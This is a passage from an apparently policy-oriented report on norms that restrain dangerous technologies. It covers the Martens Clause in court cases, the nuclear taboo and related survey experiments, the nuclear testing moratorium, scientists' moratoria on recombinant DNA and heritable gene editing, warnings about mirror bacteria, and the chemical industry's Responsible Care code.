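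Shahabuddeen's other argument rested on the 1977 wording, which lists "established custom", humanity and public conscience. Established custom is already law, so if a principle had to satisfy all three conditions, the last two could only narrow existing law. He concluded that each must be able to support a principle independently. Meron's account of the drafting weakens this argument. The original text referred to "usages", habits that were not yet law, and it made sense to say that usages became law when humanity and conscience supported them. By writing "established custom" instead, the 1977 drafters may have confused existing law with one of the elements that form it.

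Shahabuddeen proposed judging what public conscience required only from sources that "speak with authority", above all General Assembly resolutions. A 1983 resolution condemned nuclear war as "contrary to human conscience and reason". The Assembly did not adopt it unanimously, so it was poor evidence of customary law. But Shahabuddeen was using states' votes as evidence of what people found intolerable, and a large majority might be enough for that.

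This test is workable, but it assumes that governments' votes express the conscience of their people. Meron asks whose conscience counts. Harsh measures against Kosovo's Albanians had wide, at least tacit, support in Slobodan Milošević's Serbia, and fascism and antisemitism were popular in much of Europe before 1939. Public conscience can therefore favour cruelty if it simply means public opinion. Limiting it to humane opinion would require somebody to decide which opinions qualify, which would make the test less objective than Ticehurst and Shahabuddeen hoped.

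### Reprisals against civilians

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the clause more boldly in two cases about reprisals, which are illegal acts that an army commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, but some states deny that customary law also forbids them.

In March 1996 the tribunal reviewed the indictment of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader accused of ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb. He had not been arrested, so the judges decided only whether the charges had a reasonable basis. They traced the bans on attacking civilians and on taking reprisals against them to elementary considerations of humanity and the Martens Clause. Some lawyers loudly criticized the part about reprisals because they thought state practice did not support it.

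In January 2000 a panel led by Cassese ruled in the Kupreškić case, about the killing of more than a hundred Muslims in the Bosnian village of Ahmići in 1993. The judges rejected the broad reading of the Martens Clause, saying that practice did not support treating humanity and conscience as "independent sources of international law". They endorsed the moderate reading, under which judges should turn to these principles whenever a rule of humanitarian law is not precise enough.

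The judges then went beyond interpretation. They admitted that they could not show widespread practice against reprisals on civilians, but said the clause allowed *opinio juris* to count for much more than practice in this area. On that basis, they declared the ban customary. Hayashi calls this use of the clause "attenuating" because it weakens one of the two ordinary requirements for custom without abolishing it. Supporters argue that armies break humanitarian rules so often that strictly requiring consistent practice would leave civilians with little customary protection. But Hayashi reports that critics found no precedent for the method and no later decision confirming it.

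### Cassese and Meron

In a 2000 study of the clause, *Half a Loaf or Simply Pie in the Sky?*, Cassese argued that Martens had used "loose language" to solve a diplomatic problem and never meant to create new sources of law. He would accept the broad reading only with evidence both that Martens had intended it, without objection from the other delegates, and that later practice, such as court judgments, had consistently supported it. He found no evidence of either. He still saw a use for the clause in interpretation and in relaxing the requirement of state practice, as his panel had just done.

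Meron, who later became president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, published his assessment the same year in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2000), and developed it in his book. He was less interested in what Martens had intended, because he thought the clause's influence came from its moral language rather than its vague legal content. For example, he credits strong public opinion for the 1998 decision by the states founding the International Criminal Court to make recruiting child soldiers a war crime, although state practice supported the rule only weakly.

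However, Meron thought that, except in extreme cases, the principles of humanity and conscience could not outlaw a weapon on their own, and that campaigners would do better to rely on the accepted rules about civilians and unnecessary suffering. He was "far less confident" that the Martens Clause had influenced anyone on the battlefield. The cases support that doubt, since Krupp's managers and the attackers at Ahmići broke treaty rules that already applied to them, and the courts ruled only years later.

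### Has a court ever banned anything on conscience alone?

Commentators often say that no court has prohibited anything on the basis of public conscience alone, and strictly speaking this seems to be true. The Kupreškić ruling comes closest. A study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (2005) describes it, together with Martić, as resting "largely on the imperatives of humanity or public conscience". But Croatia and Bosnia had both joined Additional Protocol I in 1992, so a treaty already forbade the reprisals at issue in a war between them.

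The word "alone" makes the claim easier to defend than it sounds. In Kupreškić, public conscience made up for missing evidence of state practice, and the clause may have done the same in the Nicaragua case. If a later court followed Cassese's panel, a state that had not joined the protocol would have a new duty. Public conscience has therefore helped judges extend existing rules to more states and more kinds of war, but they have not used it to ban a weapon that no treaty mentioned.

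Most later uses of the clause have been cautious. In the Hadžihasanović case, three Bosnian army officers argued that the 1977 treaty on civil wars did not make commanders liable for failing to punish their troops. The Yugoslavia tribunal answered in 2002 that the clause prevented it from treating the treaty's silence as permission, and it found the duty to punish in customary law. It applied the same reasoning to the wanton destruction of towns in 2004. Distefano and Henry report broad agreement that humanity and conscience are at least "material" sources, meaning influences that states draw on when they make law.

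### Who could bring a case about a new technology

States and campaigners have since invoked the clause against autonomous weapons, but it would be hard to bring a case about any new technology before an international court. The ICJ decides disputes only between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion, but the opinion is not binding. Specialised UN agencies can request one only on matters within their own work, which is why the court declined to answer a question about nuclear weapons from the World Health Organization on the same day it answered a similar one from the Assembly.

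A private company can't be a defendant before the ICJ. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, and its statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, which leaves little room for public conscience to fill gaps. The defendants at Nuremberg were Krupp's managers, not the firm, and the Allies could try them only because they had occupied Germany. In 1951 the American high commissioner released Alfried Krupp and restored his property.

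The clause also belongs to the law of armed conflict and protects civilians and soldiers in war, so it has little bearing on a company training a powerful AI model in peacetime. However, in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters, and said that considerations of humanity were "even more exacting in peace than in war". A government that knew of a similar danger from a company on its territory might face the same argument, but the claim would be against the government, not the company.

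National courts can hear claims against companies, but usually only under national law. The best-known exception, an American statute of 1789, lets foreigners sue in the United States over certain violations of international law. In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that foreigners could not use it against foreign corporations. Claims against American companies face other obstacles, including having to show that the violation is one of the few that nearly all states recognise. An appeal to public conscience where no rule exists would fail that test.

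## Nuclear weapons: eight decades without use, and a testing halt without a treaty in force

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Many American officials expected otherwise. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services), predicted that the world would accept nuclear weapons "as soon as people could lay their hands upon them".

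Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that revulsion at nuclear weapons gradually became a taboo on using them first. She argues that without the taboo, some country would probably have used the bomb again during the Cold War. She accepts that deterrence and luck also mattered, and does not claim that the taboo explains most of the record of non-use. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traced the taboo largely to peace movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, which promoted it against the wishes of the US government.

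### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States had a few hundred atomic bombs and China had none. The Joint Chiefs gave military reasons for not using them. The stock was too small to use up in Asia when Europe might need it, Korea offered few good targets, and a bomb that failed to decide the war would no longer deter anyone. Officials also worried about the world's reaction. A State Department officer warned that, regardless of its military results, other countries saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister hurried to Washington.

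Dean Rusk, then a senior diplomat, recalled that the head of the air force had tried to breach a dam on the Yalu River with the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal. The bomb left only a small scar on the dam. The general reported that only a nuclear weapon would work, and Truman refused to use one.

The evidence from Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, is better because he wanted to be free to use the bomb and complained in private about the obstacles. In March 1953 he told his National Security Council that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted at the same meeting that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The remark stayed secret until 1996, so Dulles was not trying to impress the public or Moscow.

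The Korean War ended before it was clear whether the nuclear taboo would hold. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks failed, and a few weeks later China accepted terms. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual decision. That is plausible, but Eisenhower may well have been ready to use the bomb, as he wrote in his memoirs.

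The United States lost a long war in Vietnam to an enemy without nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. He said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with the decision not to use them. In 1967 one of Johnson's aides listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which he labelled "virtually unthinkable", was to devastate part of North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons.

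In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, told State Department planners about hypothetical weapons that would use a small nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. The planners rejected even a version in which the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. Officials weighing only the effects on Vietnam would have distinguished between these designs, so the planners' reaction is good evidence of a taboo.

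Some generals were more willing to consider using nuclear weapons. In early 1968, during the siege of American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak, but rumours still caused an outcry.

President Nixon seems to have had no moral objection to nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff planned Operation Duck Hook, a huge attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. He cancelled it after mass protests that October. Tannenwald argues that other people's taboo against nuclear weapons constrained Nixon, although he did not share it. But the protesters opposed the whole war and did not know about the nuclear plans, and Nixon cancelled the conventional part of the operation too.

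By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders were defending the taboo themselves. Nearly a thousand nuclear weapons were aboard American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf. Yet President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." However, the coalition's conventional forces were so strong that it had little reason to consider nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that decades of stigma had encouraged the United States to develop those conventional alternatives.

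She also thinks the taboo drew attention away from other kinds of destruction. The coalition used fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to small nuclear weapons, and wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. Many civilians later died from disease and a lack of food, clean water and medical care.

### Deterrence, usefulness and precedent

Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for non-use, explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other with nuclear weapons from the late 1950s on. It explains less well why nuclear weapons were not used in Vietnam, in Britain's war with Argentina in 1982 or in the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, since none of these enemies had the bomb. A defender of deterrence could answer that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed friends. American leaders did fear that a nuclear attack would bring China into the war, but most thought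 the Soviet Union was unlikely to follow.

The argument that nuclear weapons were not useful fits Korea better than Vietnam. In autumn 1951 an American exercise showed how hard it would be to find large groups of enemy troops in time to bomb them. Tannenwald replies, much as she and Price argued about gas, that American forces were unprepared for nuclear battle partly because Truman disliked the weapons and had done little to plan for their use. She adds that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to see good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it tended to see none. This suggests that officers' views on the bomb's usefulness were connected to their views on the bomb itself, but it doesn't show which came first.

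Some scholars speak of a tradition of non-use instead of a taboo. In their view, leaders held back out of prudence, because any country that used a nuclear weapon would make it easier for others to do the same. Leaders would break such a tradition once the benefits outweighed the harm, but a taboo should restrain them even then. Tannenwald found little sign that officials worried about precedent before the early 1960s, when the spread of nuclear weapons became an issue, so precedent explains little about non-use in the Korean War. For later decades the two accounts are hard to separate, and prudence depends partly on the norm, because breaking a precedent harms a country only if others expect that country to follow it.

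### Growing arsenals

The taboo did not slow production. The American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, while officials were complaining about the taboo. Dulles lamented in 1953 that the country was "spending such vast sums on the production of weapons we cannot use". The American stockpile reached about 31,000 in the late 1960s, and by the mid-1980s the nuclear states together had roughly 70,000 warheads. The total has since fallen to around 12,000, mainly because of the end of the Cold War and arms-control agreements.

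As Tannenwald acknowledges, this is unusual for a taboo, since it lets governments acquire the forbidden object and openly prepare to use it.

### Survey experiments on nuclear use

Older polls suggested that Americans had turned against nuclear weapons. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, support for Truman's decision to bomb Japan fell from 85% immediately after the war to 45% by 2015. But respondents in those polls did not have to choose between using the bomb and losing American soldiers.

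In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether military advantage makes people more willing to use nuclear weapons. They gave a sample of Americans a story about a terrorist laboratory developing a nuclear weapon, and varied how likely nuclear and conventional strikes were to destroy it. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Most respondents therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but for many the strike's greater effectiveness outweighed it.

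Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice Truman faced in 1945. According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans read in July 2015 that Iran had attacked a US warship and that Congress had declared war. The president could march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians. The researchers report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56% preferred the nuclear strike. Another group read that the air strike would use conventional weapons and kill just as many people, and 67% preferred it to the invasion. The difference of 11 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of how much the word "nuclear" reduced support for the strike. The number of victims mattered even less. Sagan reported in a talk that 60% approved of the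 nuclear attack whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk:

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Support for killing 100,000 civilians | Support for killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| No figure given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
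| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save just 100 soldiers. Support was much higher among people with punitive views on matters such as the death penalty. The overall figures look lower than those from 2015, but they do not show that the taboo has grown stronger, because the respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, balanced by political party, and not a representative sample.

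Later in the same survey, Slovic and colleagues offered people who had seen only the 2-million-death strike a second option, a strike that would kill 100,000. Total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%. One respondent described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". Advisers could influence a president the same way, deliberately or not, by listing an extreme option.

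Dill, Sagan and Valentino's *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) compared American attitudes with those in Britain, France and Israel. Schwartz (2024) ran experiments in the United States and India that randomly varied which country used a nuclear weapon. According to the summary in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and people judged allies no more harshly than their own government. In 1950 an influential American policy paper predicted that people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would be more likely than Americans to doubt that a nuclear war was just. If Schwartz's results hold more widely, leaders may sometimes overestimate foreign outrage. But none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear the consequences.

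The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering nuclear weapons in wartime. This seems right for a desperate war in which a president wants to use them. It would be too strong as a claim about public attitudes in general, because about 70% of all the choices in the 2024 survey were for continuing the ground war. The experiments also show that a slightly different list of options can change the answer, which is a problem for anyone who measures public conscience by polling, including campaigners who cite polls on autonomous weapons.

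### Officials and institutions

Defenders of the taboo reply that presidents do not put the decision to launch a missile to a public vote. Tannenwald argued in 1999, before any of these experiments, that the taboo had grown well beyond public opinion into arms-control agreements, diplomacy and the convictions of people in office. A president who used the bomb would have to defend the decision to allies and at the United Nations. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on the reasons for non-use, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested, and objects to the theory behind it.

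This reply explains how restraint could survive a poll showing public support for using nuclear weapons, but it makes the taboo depend on who holds office. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with his rejection of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He said that using them would have been militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable, but Nixon did not share that moral objection.

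It also leaves open whether officials' convictions count as public conscience. Tannenwald's history suggests those convictions came partly from the public, since Americans had turned against first use by 1954, well before most policymakers. The later experiments don't contradict this, because people may sincerely oppose first use in general yet abandon that view when a scenario puts thousands of soldiers at risk.

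### The halt to nuclear testing

Countries test nuclear weapons to learn whether new designs work, so a limit on testing restricts development in a way that the taboo on use does not. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts how protests about health and the environment led to a 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground, under water and in space. The nuclear states continued testing underground. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France continued until January 1996 and China until July 1996, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a complete ban. The French tests in the Pacific provoked protests and consumer boycotts, and France ended the series early.

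The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but thirty years later it is still not in force. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported 179 ratifications in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

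India and Pakistan each held a short series of tests in May 1998 and then stopped. North Korea, the only country known to have tested in this century, did so six times between 2006 and 2017. The UN Security Council ordered it not to test again after the first, so the next five tests broke a binding order. Other countries refrained from testing even though they were under no such order.

Monitoring helps explain why the halt has lasted. The treaty provides for 321 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material. Most already operate, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. A government that sets off a sizeable nuclear explosion can therefore expect others to find out, so it has reason to worry about its reputation.

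Very small nuclear explosions are harder to detect, especially in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States used ordinary explosives to learn how to detect such tests, which China is alleged to conduct in secret.

The United States also has selfish reasons not to test. It has carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, compared with China's 45, and can use the data in computer simulations. The experts consulted for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and that testing would help them catch up.

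President Trump nevertheless put the halt in doubt in October 2025, when he told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought Trump meant missiles. Later statements from his vice-president and defence secretary did not make clear what he meant.

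Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both denied. At the end of August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still spoke of a resumption as something to prevent, warning that it could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race.

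### The four questions applied to use and testing

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Korea, 1950–53 | Yes, of any specific ban | Yes, especially in 1953 | Yes, but the truce came before a final decision | In part, through the small stockpile and lack of targets in the early years |
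| United States in Vietnam | Yes, of any specific ban | Able, and some leaders were tempted | Yes, through to defeat | In part, through fear of a wider war with China |
| United States against Iraq, 1991 | Yes, of any specific ban | Able, but hardly tempted | Little pressure | Largely, through conventional superiority |
| United States, underground testing since 1992 | Mostly | Able, with limited temptation | Yes, for 34 years, though now in doubt | Largely, through its lead in test data |
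| North Korea, testing 2006–17 | No, after its first test | Yes | No | No restraint to explain |

The lack of a specific ban did not make nuclear strikes lawful. The ordinary rules protecting civilians already restricted attacks on cities, and the ICJ's 1996 opinion left only extreme self-defence clearly unresolved. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

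The American testing halt also began with a law. In 1992 Congress imposed a temporary moratorium and strict limits on later tests, including a ban after September 1996 that would lapse if another country tested. Other countries did, so the United States has since refrained from testing mostly as a matter of policy.

India's restraint is harder to explain by self-interest, because it has tested far less than the United States and has more to learn from testing. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said that India's hydrogen bomb had fallen short of its intended power and that the country needed to test again. India did not, but by then it had a nuclear trade agreement with the United States that a new test would have put at risk. The agreement gave India a material reason to keep its promise, although the penalty would hardly have existed if other countries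 had regarded testing as normal.

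## Scientists' moratoria and industry codes since 1974

The norms against gas and nuclear weapons mostly did not restrict research or production. Since 1974, scientists have tried several times to halt research, and some industries have written codes for how their members should run factories.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that most genetics laboratories used. Berg stopped the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

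By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had found an easier method. They put a gene for antibiotic resistance into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange, and *E. coli* carrying the plasmid became resistant. Other laboratories asked for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

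In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter with eleven signatures, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

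As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, agrees, but nobody inspected laboratories. The moratorium was also narrow. Other gene splicing continued, and in November 1974 Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique.

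In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. The organisers kept military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Most participants wanted to resume work under strict precautions, but Cohen, Joshua Lederberg and James Watson voted against the final document. Watson had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

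The guidelines were binding on scientists with NIH grants. Companies and researchers funded by other federal agencies had no duty to follow them, though Grace reports that others did so voluntarily. Congress debated wider controls but passed none. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* notes that Asilomar's ideas were meant for academic research, and that standards for industry's products came later.

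The field's small size helped. Many of the people who could do the risky experiments knew one another, and the signatories included Cohen and Boyer, whose method everyone wanted to use. Berg's colleagues also described the letter at scientific meetings before publishing it. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, an audience in Belgium generally agreed with the plan, and twelve scientists from Western Europe and Israel then asked the European Molecular Biology Organization to consider safety rules and special laboratories. Two of them hoped to use the technique themselves, so they had an interest in finding a safe way to continue.

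Having one main funder helped even more once the guidelines replaced the moratorium. A scientist who broke the guidelines risked losing NIH support for an entire laboratory to gain a head start of perhaps a few months. Grace also lists fear of legal liability and of future legislation among the factors that seemed to matter. Scientists therefore had selfish reasons to comply, although the letter had done much to create those reasons by telling the public and the NIH about the danger.

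### He Jiankui and heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations can inherit. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool developed in 2012, made it feasible for many laboratories. When scientists began calling for a moratorium, the Stanford Law School blog post *On Asilomars* compared the situation to the 1975 Asilomar conference.

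In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use. The committee did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met.

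In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safer ways to protect the babies from their father's infection. A third edited child was born the following year. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, evaded supervision and used a forged ethical approval. No funder could have stopped him the way the NIH could have stopped researchers in the 1970s.

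Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut of Stanford said they had tried to talk him out of them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, learned of the pregnancy by email months before the announcement. Mello objected and asked not to hear more about it, but remained an adviser until the news broke. None of them alerted the public. Their private disapproval had no visible effect on He Jiankui, who apparently expected fame.

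In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China's health ministry had forbidden the implantation of edited embryos in 2003, but its rules carried little punishment, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, implanting edited embryos has been a crime in its own right in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

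The 2015 statement therefore failed to stop the first scientist known to be both able and determined to edit a baby's genes. Most other scientists did refrain, but they may have had other reasons. Many countries prohibit the procedure, it can cause unintended mutations, and couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos. Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, a few months after gene-therapy societies had called for a ten-year moratorium.

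### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. All known life has right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against making one, and the international research community took up the subject, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*.

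Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, warns that human antibodies and the defences of animals and crops might not work against mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise them either, so mirror bacteria could spread with little to stop them.

No research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who signed the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. This was a real but fairly small sacrifice, because nobody could have finished one soon. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the goal ten to thirty years away and says the policy discussion is only emerging.

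*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict mirror-life research. But they have to decide which steps toward a mirror cell to forbid. Mirror proteins last longer in the body and could make good drugs, and biologists trying to build ordinary cells from scratch may solve problems that would also help someone make a mirror cell. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The main test of whether researchers heed the scientists' warning will come if those projects make a mirror cell cheap to build.

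### Technologies that seemed too valuable to refuse

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has looked for larger sacrifices. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or other concerns that would not directly affect them. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, draws lessons from three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

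AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, a form of geoengineering, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have nevertheless prevented most of the research. Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive through regulation, in some cases giving up tens of billions of dollars a year. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But the first such trial for Covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

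AI Impacts concluded that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation supports those norms. A drug company that defied regulators by infecting volunteers would pay fines and lose its standing among doctors. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

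Restricting deployment can slow development too. Nuclear plants initially became cheaper as companies built more of them, but after about 1970 regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The norm against geoengineering sustains itself in a similar way, because opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe and also oppose the experiments that could show it.

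Scientists have particular influence while a field is still small, but a few prominent people can also reverse a norm. AI Impacts reports that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone in its cases was really tempted to go ahead. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, so no single company could charge for most of the value. Pfizer might have sold few extra vaccines by finishing a month earlier. Binding rules also restricted nuclear power and medical trials, so of the three cases, only geoengineering offers much evidence about norms without law. AI Impacts thinks some of the lessons apply to AI, which others dispute. But it expects AI companies to profit more easily from their technology.

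Even the geoengineering norm has mainly influenced people who care what climate scientists think. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without official permission, and the company began selling "cooling credits". The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The public did not distinguish much between companies, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. Jennifer Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found that the codes appeared in industries that people considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

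The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to follow it. The code listed more than a hundred management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to reduce waste continuously, for example, but a company could satisfy this by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

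King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories above a certain size must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, including a few years before the code.

They first weighted each chemical by its danger, based on how much of it must be accidentally released before the law requires an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the first counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. They then estimated each plant's expected pollution from its size and branch of the industry. They subtracted this estimate from the plant's actual emissions and put the result on a common scale to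 get its relative emissions. They counted a firm as improving if the average relative emissions of its plants, weighted by plant size, fell from one year to the next.

Firms in the programme were dirtier than others in the same branches of the industry, and tended to operate in dirtier branches. They did not improve faster than non-members after joining, and in two of the four main statistical models they improved more slowly. In the other two, which controlled for lasting differences between firms or plants, the effect of membership was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These two models were a weak test because their estimates of that effect relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

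The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the firms outside it, but acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. In later estimates, which tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join, members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001.

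The code may have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Its main method found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Another method found that it prevented only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It would make sense for the code to reduce accidents more than pollution, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher routine emissions do neither.

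### How a code without penalties attracts polluters

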